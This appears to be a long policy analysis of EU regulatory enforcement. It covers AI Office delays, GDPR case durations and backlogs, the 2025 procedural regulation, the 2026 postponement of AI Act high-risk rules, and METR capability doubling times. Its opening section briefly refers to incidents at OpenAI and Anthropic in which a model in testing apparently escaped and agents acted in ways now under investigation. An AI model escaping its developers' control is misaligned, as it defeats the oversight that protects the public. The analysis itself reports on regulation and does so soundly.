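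These dates do little to support the claim that a small office acts slowly. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday. If it opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, as Bloomberg's sources expect, they will come four or five months after the powers began. Christoph calls enforcement of the Digital Services Act the closest precedent. The Act's duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December. The team enforcing the Act had more staff and long experience of competition cases but started about as fast. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

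The first steps are a weak test of staffing, though, because they take little staff time. Sending a questionnaire to thirty companies is only slightly more work than sending it to three, but somebody has to read and check every reply. A shortage of staff would show up at that stage, or in cases that the Office never opens.

The delays in the incident cases also have several causes. Until 2 August the Office could not compel anyone. For about two months after that, it relied on documents that were provided voluntarily, in line with its stated preference for dialogue, so that part of the wait was mostly a choice. Since October it has waited for replies and assessed them, and more investigators could probably have shortened the assessment. The Commission has not published the dates on which the replies arrived. It also declined to say when OpenAI had reported another incident, which became public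 in September, although the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The better evidence for the staffing claim comes from late 2024, when only about 30 people were working on the Act. Voss complained at the time that companies had waited months for a template for describing their training data, and that the Commission had begun consulting on the banned practices only three months before the bans applied. The guidelines on those practices came out two days after the bans took effect. These were writing tasks with known deadlines and no opposing party to delay them, so a larger team would probably have finished sooner.

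More staff would not remove the main legal obstacle in the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A company can reply that the exemption is in the article defining the Act's scope, so Article 55 never applies to a model that is still in testing. The outcome may also depend on whether the model was already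 on sale in some form when it escaped.

Only the Court of Justice can settle this, and only after someone brings a case. Officials who expect an appeal have good reason to prepare carefully before they open an investigation, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay comes from that preparation or from a shortage of investigators.

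## Case statistics: how long GDPR enforcement takes

The AI Office has not been enforcing the AI Act long enough to show how long its cases will take. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a much longer record. It has applied since May 2018, and its regulators deal with many of the same companies.

One Austrian complaint shows how slow GDPR enforcement can be. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority orders YouTube to honor data access request after 5-year case* (2025), a user asked YouTube in October 2018 for a copy of the data it held on him. YouTube pointed him to download tools and its privacy policy, but didn't tell him how long it kept the data. In January 2019 noyb, a campaign group chaired by Max Schrems, complained on his behalf to the Austrian data protection authority. On 7 August 2025 the authority ordered Google, which owns YouTube, to answer in full. It later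 confirmed the decision to the news agency AFP, whose story ran in Malay Mail (2025). noyb (2025) puts the delay at five and a half years, but the dates it gives are more than six and a half years apart. The GDPR gives a company one month to answer such a request, and Austrian law gives the authority six months to decide a complaint.

### From complaint to court

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a single authority leads each case that involves people in several member states, normally the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok. People can still complain to their own country's authority, which then passes the complaint to the lead authority. Two-thirds of the complaints the Irish authority has led since 2018 reached it this way, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

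The lead authority investigates, hears the company and writes a draft decision. The other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote. The lead authority then issues the final decision, which the company can challenge in court.

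The YouTube complaint stalled at the start. Google argued that Ireland, not Austria, should handle it. The argument failed, but noyb says it greatly prolonged the case. Google also claimed that the user's request was too vague, although he had listed the data he wanted.

Other cases wait after the investigators have finished. In October 2019 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It completed its inquiry reports in March 2021 and sent the health service a draft decision in December 2025, four years and nine months later. Because the fact-finding was done and no foreign authority had to agree in this domestic case, most of the delay looks like time spent waiting in a queue.

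Disputes between authorities add more time. In December 2022 the Board told the Irish authority to investigate further issues in noyb's complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Irish authority sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order new investigations. The EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025, more than two years after the Board's decision.

Companies can also sue before a final decision. A user asked Meta in 2018 for data that its automated tools did not provide. The Irish authority issued a preliminary draft decision on his complaint in October 2025, and in December Meta went to court to challenge the draft.

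Collecting a fine can take years after the final decision. An Irish court must confirm each fine before the authority can collect it. The authority has issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, including more than €530 million in 2025, but in 2025 it collected only €125,000, from a Dublin education board. LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine in November 2024, and thirteen months later the High Court was still hearing arguments about what kind of appeal Irish law allows. TikTok appealed against a €530 million fine for sending European users' data to China. In November 2025 the court put the order to stop those transfers on hold until it decides the appeal, so the delay also affects users.

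### Two pictures of the same system

Most published figures count outcomes rather than measure how long cases take, and noyb and the Irish authority have used them to describe enforcement very differently. The table shows how the YouTube complaint would be counted under each method.

| Who counted | Cases covered | Result | The YouTube complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| noyb, May 2023 | Over 800 complaints that noyb filed | 85.9% undecided | Undecided |
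| noyb, from official data for 2018–2023 | All cases before EU authorities | 1.3% ended in a fine | A case without a fine |
| Irish authority, end of 2025 | 1,927 complaints that it leads | 79% concluded | Not included |

*5 Years of the GDPR* (noyb, 2023) reports that more than 58% of noyb's complaints had been pending for over 18 months. Authorities had made a legal finding in only 3.9%. The parties had settled or withdrawn roughly 6%, and another 3.4% had ended in some other way, for example because the company had left the EU market.

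Both noyb and the Irish authority can be right, because they count different complaints and mean different things by a result. noyb brings cases to get a ruling, often against very large companies that will fight it. Many ordinary complainants only want a company to give them their data or delete it. The Irish authority often gets them that through "amicable resolution", a settlement between the company and the complainant. Of the 975 cross-border complaints it had concluded by April 2023, 83% ended this way, according to the Data Protection Commission's *One-Stop-Shop Cross-Border Complaints Statistics Report to April 2023*.

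A settlement may be all that the complainant wanted, and it is usually quicker than a decision. But the authority does not rule on whether the organisation broke the law, so the next person with the same problem has to file a new complaint. This matters in Ireland, where 87% of these complaints concerned ten organisations.

The share of complaints concluded is also a poor guide to how long the others wait. Authorities tend to close easy complaints first, so the difficult ones accumulate. In April 2023, 22% of the open Irish complaints were waiting for a larger inquiry to end. An earlier release, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC publishes statistical report on handling of cross-border complaints under GDPR's One-Stop-Shop*, reported that many of the complaints still open from 2018 and 2019 were also waiting for larger inquiries.

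The Irish authority had concluded 634 complaints by the end of 2021 and 1,519 by the end of 2025. It concluded 145 in 2024 and 208 in 2025, which implies 532 in 2022 and 2023 together, or about 266 a year. The 43% rise that the authority reports for 2025 is therefore only a partial recovery from the drop in 2024.

In 2025 the authority received 315 cross-border complaints as lead and concluded 208, so the number still open rose by about a third, to 408. At the 2025 rate of closures, those 408 would take about two years to clear even with no new complaints. Little's law would give a similar average wait if the backlog were stable, but it is growing.

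Formal inquiries move more slowly. The Irish authority had 87 open at the end of 2025 and issued ten final decisions that year. At that rate, the open inquiries would take almost nine years to finish. That estimate is probably too high, because the authority also issued 92 provisional decisions in 2025 and should be able to finalize some of them soon.

In the EU, 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities result in a fine, according to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025), which uses European Data Protection Board statistics. The share ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, with Ireland at 0.26%. For 2022, noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) reports 140,106 proceedings and 1,819 fines.

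The share of cases ending in a fine measures punishment, not speed. An authority that gets a company to answer a user within a week without fining it scores no better than one that never opens the file. Ireland had one of the lowest shares but by far the highest total fines, averaging about €476 million a year. noyb also compares GDPR fines with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in Spain in 2022, but speeding tickets follow measured offences, while complaints are allegations, some of them unfounded.

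The totals are also hard to compare between countries. In 2025 the authorities were still working on a joint project to report their workloads uniformly. The counts exclude people who gave up before complaining, and Access Now (2022) found cross-border complaints much harder to lodge than national ones.

### Money, staff and the dispute over Ireland

The authorities mostly blame a lack of resources. FRA, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, held 70 interviews with their staff in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. A large majority of interviewees called inadequate money and staff a major obstacle. Authorities have to deal with every complaint, including petty and repetitive ones, so many put complaints ahead of other work, and some could not open investigations on their own initiative. Several had trouble hiring lawyers and IT specialists because private employers compete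 for them. In some countries, general civil service competitions brought in generalists who then needed training.

Heads of public bodies rarely say that they have enough money, and interviews cannot show how much faster an authority would work with more funding. But the interviewees also described duties they neglect, which makes their account more believable because it reflects badly on them.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, disagrees about the cause, writing in *5 years* (2023) that a lack of funding "does not appear to be the primary cause" of weak enforcement against large technology companies. The combined budgets of the national authorities doubled from €167 million in 2016 to about €338 million in 2022 (ICCL gives €327 million elsewhere). The Irish budget grew almost fivefold over the same period, to €23 million, one of the five largest in the EU. Yet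 by early 2023 the Irish authority had completed only eight cross-border investigations as lead authority, compared with 60 in Germany and 54 in France.

The comparison is rough because Germany's federal and state authorities together had more than four times Ireland's budget, and an investigation of Meta is likely to take longer than one of a mid-sized retailer. But eight is still a small number for the country where many of the largest companies have their European headquarters.

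ICCL also found that the Board had overruled 75% of the eight Irish decisions, or six. The Irish Times reported in *Three-quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023) that the Board had overruled only one other country, in one case. ICCL says the Irish share rises to 88% without three decisions from January 2023, but it also says this leaves five decisions, and no whole number out of five gives 88%. The votes concerned how tough the Irish authority was, not how fast, though each dispute also lengthened the case.

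The Irish authority has disputed such counts before. It "categorically rejected" an earlier report that it had sent the Board only four draft decisions by May 2021, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*.

More recent Irish figures partly support each side. The budget rose by another quarter between 2022 and 2025, to €29 million, and the authority had 295 staff at the end of 2025. It still closed fewer cross-border complaints in 2025 than in an average year in 2022 and 2023, so money alone did not raise output. But in 2025 its budget grew by only about €1 million, while new cases of all kinds, including requests for advice, rose by 45% to 16,160. The authority says this directly affected how quickly it could respond, and that many people had used AI to write their complaints, which made the files longer and more complex.

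The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of cases. An authority with many small complaints can close more of them by hiring more case handlers. Large inquiries against companies that contest every step depend more on experienced lawyers, the courts, and the authority's willingness to confront the company, so extra case handlers help little.

noyb reports that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, and concludes that authorities lack the will to act. But the Dutch authority may have spent the money on advice or on complaints that never lead to a fine, so its figures alone do not prove a lack of will.

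Austria decided the YouTube case, so Ireland's regulator does not explain the delay. While the complaint was pending, the Austrian authority's staff grew from 43 in 2020 to 60 by early 2025, but there are signs that it was still overloaded. It limited each person to two complaints a month until the Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that it could not refuse complaints because of their number alone. noyb treats the limit as a trick to avoid work, but an authority with too many complaints and too few staff would also have reason to ration them. Google's argument about Ireland accounts for part of the delay, though it is hard to believe that one question of competence needed six years of legal work.

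National procedure is another cause. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) notes that a 2020 review found major differences between countries in how authorities handle cases. According to noyb, French and Swedish authorities do not treat complainants as parties to their own cases, and the Polish authority requires them to travel to Warsaw to photograph the file.

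### Deadlines from April 2027

Legislators responded to these problems with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which sets common procedures for cross-border cases. The Commission proposed it in July 2023, the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in June 2025, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*. It applies from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*. These rules, which are meant to speed up enforcement, will start to apply almost seven years after the 2020 review.

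The deadlines below come directly from the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). Summaries that give a single deadline for a draft decision, either 12 or 15 months, describe only one type of case.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Authority that received the complaint passes it to the presumed lead | 6 weeks |
| Presumed lead confirms its role or refers a dispute over it to the Board | 6 weeks |
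| Lead sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| Lead submits a draft decision in a simple case | 12 months after confirming |
| Lead submits a draft decision in any other case | 15 months after confirming |
| Extension for an exceptionally complex case | Up to 12 months, once |
| Lead revises its draft or goes to the Board after objections | 3 months |
| Lead adopts the final decision if nobody objects | 1 month |

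The early summary of key issues may matter as much as the deadlines. Until now, other authorities have often not seen a case properly until they received the draft decision, and an objection at that point could force the lead authority to investigate again. Under the new rules, they can comment on the scope of the investigation at the start, and if the authorities cannot agree, the Board decides. Afterwards, they can reopen the scope only in limited circumstances.

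If each authority uses all the time it is allowed, a complex complaint can still take about two and a half years to reach a draft decision and more than three to reach a final one after a dispute at the Board. That would be about half as long as the YouTube complaint took. Any court case would add more time.

An authority that misses a deadline faces few consequences, since its late steps and decisions remain valid. A complainant who sues over the authority's inaction can cite the missed deadline, and the court must take it into account. If the lead authority misses even an extended deadline, another authority that had warned of an urgent need to act can take provisional measures in its own country.

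The regulation also introduces early resolution for complaints about individual rights, such as access to data or its deletion. If an authority has evidence that the company has resolved the problem, it informs the complainant, and the complaint ends unless the complainant objects within four weeks. Matheson notes that the authority makes this finding itself, whereas Irish amicable resolution is an agreement between the two sides. Since 163 of the 208 cross-border complaints that Ireland concluded in 2025 ended amicably, early resolution could shorten more cases than the deadlines do. It works only if the company resolves the problem, which Google did not do in the YouTube case.

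The deadlines apply only to complaints lodged and investigations opened after the April 2027 date, so a lead authority could not miss the 15-month deadline until around autumn 2028. The existing backlog has no deadlines, and authorities may delay old cases further to meet the deadlines on new ones, much as American agencies gave priority to rules with a court deadline.

The Board will also have to publish the average duration of concluded cases, a figure that has been hard to find. Because this average leaves out cases that are still open, an authority will look faster while it ignores its oldest files and slower in the year it clears them.

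### What carries over to the AI Act

Most of the delays caused by the one-stop-shop will not recur under the rules on general-purpose AI models, because the Commission alone enforces them. A company cannot argue that another country should handle its case, and national authorities cannot force a vote on the Commission's draft. Delays inside a single authority can still recur, because the Commission also has to hear the company, write a decision that will hold up in court and wait for a ruling if the company appeals.

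The AI Office will also depend on companies for most of the facts. Throughout the Irish authority's inquiry, TikTok said it did not store European users' data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that some of the data had been stored there, and the authority had to open a second inquiry in July. The AI Office is in a similar position with OpenAI and Anthropic, which hold the records of what their agents did.

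Complaints put less pressure on AI regulators than on data protection authorities. Under the GDPR, a complainant can sue an authority that does not handle the complaint, and noyb has done so repeatedly. The AI Act lets people report suspected breaches but gives them no comparable right to a decision. This keeps minor cases from overwhelming a small office, but it also makes it easier for the office to avoid awkward ones.

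The GDPR is a closer guide for high-risk systems, which national authorities will mostly supervise. Its record suggests that results will vary widely between countries. Data protection authorities will do part of the supervision, as some officials FRA interviewed thought they might.

Data protection authorities have also brought cases against AI companies under the GDPR. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into X, formerly Twitter, over its use of Europeans' public posts to train the Grok AI models. At the end of 2025, after several rounds of questions, the authority was still gathering information.

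Italy's authority had moved much faster against OpenAI. It blocked ChatGPT by emergency order at the end of March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after making changes. The authority could act alone because OpenAI then had no establishment in the EU, so no other country had the lead. The full procedure took 21 months, ending in a €15 million fine in December 2024. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 after OpenAI appealed.

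## The 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules and its disputed causes

Authorities can bring cases only under rules that already apply. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Parliament and the Council postponed them that summer. Legislators said they did so because standards and national authorities were running late. Some critics think legislators mainly wanted to please industry, and others think the EU institutions wanted more time for themselves. These explanations are easier to test than most because the same law moved some of the Act's dates, left others unchanged and added a new ban.

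### A start date that depended on the Commission

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other compliance support. Under the full draft that the Council of the EU circulated, the Commission would first formally decide that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would then start six months later for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. If the Commission decided late or never, the rules would start anyway on the latest possible dates, shown in the last row of the table.

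| Commission decides on | Stand-alone systems | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2026 | 2 March 2027 | 2 September 2027 |
| 2 March 2027 | 2 September 2027 | 2 March 2028 |
| 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 June 2028 |
| After 2 August 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The support measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines. The draft did not define "adequate" or give the Commission a deadline for deciding. The Commission could therefore have started the rules early by judging its own guidelines adequate, or let them start on the latest dates by doing nothing. A company planning in spring 2026 would have had to allow for a start any time from early 2027 to December.

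The Commission did not assess the proposal's impact in the usual way. It called the amendments technical and wrote that no policy options could "meaningfully be tested and compared". In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the Parliament, Niestadt (2026) points out that the Commission's own handbook requires an impact assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options. The Commission did have a choice, since within four months the Parliament and the Council had both picked a different option.

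### Why legislators preferred fixed dates

The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Both dropped the conditional start and fixed the Commission's latest possible start dates, 16 and 12 months after the original ones. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, members wanted "predictability and legal certainty".

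Business groups were divided over how to set the new start date. Niestadt reports that the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place, and that SME United, which represents small firms, also wanted the start date tied to the standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates, the same ones that legislators chose. The Commission had already proposed those dates as the latest on which the rules could start, so the match is weak evidence of CCIA's influence.

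Legislators gave up the possibility of an earlier start, but this probably made little difference. The Commission would have had to decide before June 2027 to bring the stand-alone rules forward, and by October 2026 it had cited only one of the five foundational standards. In a non-binding recital, legislators asked the Commission to have the support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays".

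Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed over products covered by existing safety laws. This disagreement, not the dates, held up the final deal. The approach of 2 August may have helped the side that wanted changes for these products, because the standards were late and, without a deal, the old high-risk rules would have applied without them. Legislators eventually exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law, a change unrelated to the late standards.

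### What companies were missing

In the law's recitals, reproduced on euaiact.com as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, legislators attributed the postponement to "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the slow designation of national authorities. The Commission is responsible for common specifications and much of the guidance, so this explanation does not blame only the standards bodies and the member states.

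The clearest example is the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Article 6 of the Act required the Commission to publish them, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, six months before the rules were due to start. The Commission missed the deadline, and in late May Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, still described the guidelines as a draft. The Commission had had eighteen months to prepare them and, unlike with the standards, did not need a private committee's consent.

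But the deadline for the guidelines fell eleven weeks after the Commission proposed the postponement, so missing it cannot have caused the proposal. Officials may have expected to miss the deadline, or they may have given the guidelines less priority once the rules seemed likely to be postponed.

The guidelines mattered to companies at least as much as the standards. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, reports that 30% of the small firms consulted had difficulty with uncertainty about the law's scope and which rules applied, while 18% had difficulty with access to standards, guidance and other compliance tools. Among companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, 75% complained of unclear requirements and missing guidance, and 52.5% of delayed standards.

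The evidence on cost is thinner. In the same survey of volunteers, 20% expected compliance to cost at least 80% more without standards or similar tools, and 26.67% expected it to cost 20–50% more. Only 44 companies took part, and each chose which sections to answer. If only those companies answered this question, the percentages fit either 15 or 30 replies, so three or six companies gave the highest estimate. The surveyed companies also had an interest in a later date.

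Companies can comply without harmonised standards, but for some biometric systems the lack of standards and national authorities could have made compliance impossible. A provider of remote biometric identification can assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, and most states had not yet set up an authority to approve one. Hanane Taidi, who heads the TIC Council, an association of testing companies, said that until the national structures exist "the system cannot fully function" (Armangau, in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*).

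Providers of hiring or credit-scoring software assess their own products with or without standards. The gaps meant higher costs and more legal risk for them, but they could still have sold their products. Legislators could have postponed only the rules that nobody could follow, but they postponed all the high-risk rules because, they wrote, the extra costs did "not justify maintaining their initial date of application". That is a political judgment, because it weighs costs to companies against the protection of job applicants and borrowers.

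### The competitiveness agenda

EU leaders decided to cut regulation before the AI Act's standards fell behind schedule. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported that excessive regulation was holding back European companies. That November, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in their Budapest declaration. Since then, the Commission has proposed ten packages of amendments, on subjects including agriculture, defence and chemicals, according to the Council's press release on the final vote. The AI amendment was part of the seventh. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, described simplification as a "support tool to EU competitiveness" and predicted that the seventh package would save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

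Many of the changes to the AI Act were unrelated to late standards. Niestadt cites a Commission estimate that the proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would have come from ending companies' duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that their staff understand AI. Changing the high-risk dates would have saved between €68 million and €204 million. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk.

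The decision to amend the Act was political and came first, but that does not settle why the dates moved. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, after the standards bodies and many governments had missed their deadlines that August. This sequence fits the administrative explanation, but it would also fit if the Commission already wanted to help industry and the missed deadlines gave it a good reason to do so.

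The two members who led the Parliament's work on the law described it differently in the press release on the June vote. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said that members were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the law was about "establishing legal certainty by extending certain timelines". Both voted for the same dates but may well have had different reasons.

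Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), a law firm note, attributes the changes to the AI Act both to "sustained industry pressure" and to doubts about whether the EU could publish its guidance in time. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) reported the proposal as a response to Big Tech, and noted that business and the US government had opposed European tech rules. A Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation".

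The evidence that pressure from the United States moved the dates is only circumstantial. The rules on general-purpose models affect the largest American AI developers more directly than the high-risk rules do, and legislators left the general-purpose rules on schedule. Armangau reports that CCIA wanted the Commission to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk, and to change the rules on copyright outside the EU. The proposal included neither change. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen its digital laws in general, but it did not win the changes that would have helped American developers most.

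The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the law from the opposite direction to the consumer groups, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". On this view, Brussels only gained time. If that is right, companies with finished standards would have known exactly how to meet excessive requirements, and industry would have kept asking for a delay.

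### Who gains from the delay

Consumer associations and other NGOs told the European Commission in 2025 that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Some standards bodies agreed, according to the Commission.

Critics of the postponement argue that it rewarded delay. Companies that spent money to be ready for August 2026 got little for it, while competitors that waited kept theirs. The standards committee, the national governments and the Commission were all late and got more time as a result. Companies also gain time to use the exemption for systems already on the market. Some of the companies that benefit from a later start also lend experts to the committee that writes the standards. None of this shows that anyone worked slowly on purpose, but it is a good reason not to let the standards' completion date determine when the rules apply, as the Commission's proposal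 partly would have done.

The best argument for the postponement is that enforcing the rules in August 2026 would have punished companies for other people's lateness, especially small firms without legal departments. That justifies some delay, but not an exemption for systems sold during the delay, because their providers can follow the standards once they exist.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the wider package deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That is hard to reconcile with the postponement of the high-risk rules, since many of the companies that gain from it are European employers, banks and manufacturers. The criticism may better describe the package's proposed changes to data protection law.

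### Would the rules have applied in August 2026?

The table compares the help that companies had with what legislators decided. The dates and decisions come from a summary of the amended Act by Cooley, another law firm.

| Rule | Help available by mid-2026 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Code of practice and guidelines | Kept at 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | Consultation still open around 3 June | Kept at 2 August 2026 |
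| Marking the output of existing generative systems | Consultation still open around 3 June | Four more months |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | No cited standards, draft guidelines | Sixteen more months |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No standards | Added from 2 December 2026 |

The general-purpose rules support the administrative explanation, because companies had guidance, the AI Office existed, and the Commission's powers began on time. But they also support a political explanation. The high-risk rules affect a great many European companies, while the general-purpose rules affect a few dozen providers, many of them American. Legislators who listened mainly to European industry would also have postponed the high-risk rules and not the general-purpose ones.

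The transparency duties and the new ban count against a purely administrative explanation. Companies had to start labelling deepfakes and disclosing chatbots only two months after the consultation closed. Legislators gave them about four months to prepare for the new ban, although national authorities have to enforce most of it and many states had not designated those authorities. The ban also requires a developer whose system could foreseeably produce the banned material to have safeguards that match the "state-of-the-art", with no standard defining that term. Makers of hiring software would have faced much the same problem with accuracy.

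Legislators accepted that uncertainty because they saw an "urgent need" to stop nudification apps. A narrow ban costs most companies less than the documentation and testing that the high-risk rules require, so treating the two differently was reasonable. But this means legislators let missing standards delay a rule only when they think the rule can wait.

The effect of faster standards would have depended on when they arrived. If CEN and CENELEC had met their second deadline, in August 2026, the stand-alone rules would have started around May 2027, nine months late instead of sixteen. This estimate assumes that the Commission would have taken three months to cite the standards, as it did for EN 18286, and given companies the six months it proposed, and that legislators would have kept the conditional start.

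If the standards had met their first deadline and the Commission had cited them by the end of 2025, companies would have had seven months to adopt them, and legislators would have lost their main argument for a delay. Delays in setting up national authorities would not have been a sufficient argument, because the bans and transparency duties already apply in states that have no authority.

If the standards had been ready, industry would still have asked for a postponement. But legislators were willing to reject some of the relaxations the Commission proposed. They kept a simplified version of a registration duty that the Commission wanted to abolish, restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to correct bias, and cut the Commission's six-month grace period for marking AI output to four months. The stand-alone rules would therefore probably have started on time, or a few months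 late because of the missing guidelines. The main reason to doubt this is that legislators also made concessions on machinery and safety components, where they could not cite a missing standard.

The administrative explanation is weaker for AI in regulated products. When the Commission proposed the delay, the rules for these products were still more than twenty months away. JTC 21 expected its first standards in late 2026, so it could have run some months late and still finished before August 2027. The shortage of notified bodies was a better reason for delay, but the temporary permission for bodies approved under other product laws already dealt with part of it. The wish to relieve manufacturers probably mattered more for these products.

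Late standards also cannot explain why the delay was sixteen months. The Commission proposed a flexible start date no later than 2 December 2027, and legislators made that limit the fixed date. If the four missing foundational standards are in the Official Journal by mid-2027, legislators would need a different reason to postpone the rules again.

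## Comparing regulatory dates with measurements of AI capability

A sixteen-month delay would hardly matter for cement, whose main European standard has been under revision for more than ten years. AI changes faster, so it is worth asking how much it improves while a rule waits. Let D be the length of the delay and d the time in which some capability doubles. Over the delay, the capability grows by a factor of

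growth = 2^(D/d).

If the doubling time d is four months, capability doubles four times during the sixteen-month postponement of the stand-alone high-risk rules, a 16-fold increase. If d is seven months, it doubles about 2.3 times, roughly a fivefold increase. The result depends heavily on d and on which capability is doubling.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known candidate is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published such estimates since March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. A program scores the attempts,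 and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the estimated chance that the agent succeeds is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that an agent can do whatever an office worker does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times are those of a newcomer to the project.

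METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. The table lists these figures as seven, four and three months, with the first following METR's own rounding.

| Interval | d = 7 months | d = 4 months | d = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
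| Postponement of the stand-alone high-risk rules (16 months) | 4.9 | 16 | 40 |
| AI Act, from political agreement to publication (216 days) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Legal-linguistic review of the AI Act (about 74 days) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Choosing a different doubling time changes the result more than most administrative reforms would. If lawyer-linguists had reviewed the AI Act in half the time, growth before publication would have been 2.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold at a four-month doubling time, a smaller change than moving one column to the left or right makes.

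### How far to trust the numbers

METR puts the post-2023 doubling time between 107 and 161 days. Given that interval alone, growth during the postponement could range from 8-fold to 23-fold. The estimate also depends on the set of tasks, as METR's older, smaller set gave 165 days for the same years.

Errors in the horizons matter less because the growth factor is a ratio. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also double and the growth factor would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

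A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The AI Act was agreed and published while leading models were near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the growth figures for those 216 days probably overstate the progress made.

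The formula also smooths out the jumps in capability that occur when companies release new models. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to a different benchmark, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months. Its best model at the time of the AI Act deal was GPT-4, with a horizon of 24 minutes. No listed model improved on that for three months, but by the Act's publication Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 1.9 hours. The horizon had grown nearly fivefold, while the doubling time would predict less than threefold growth. The uncertainty on both horizons is wide enough to cover either figure.

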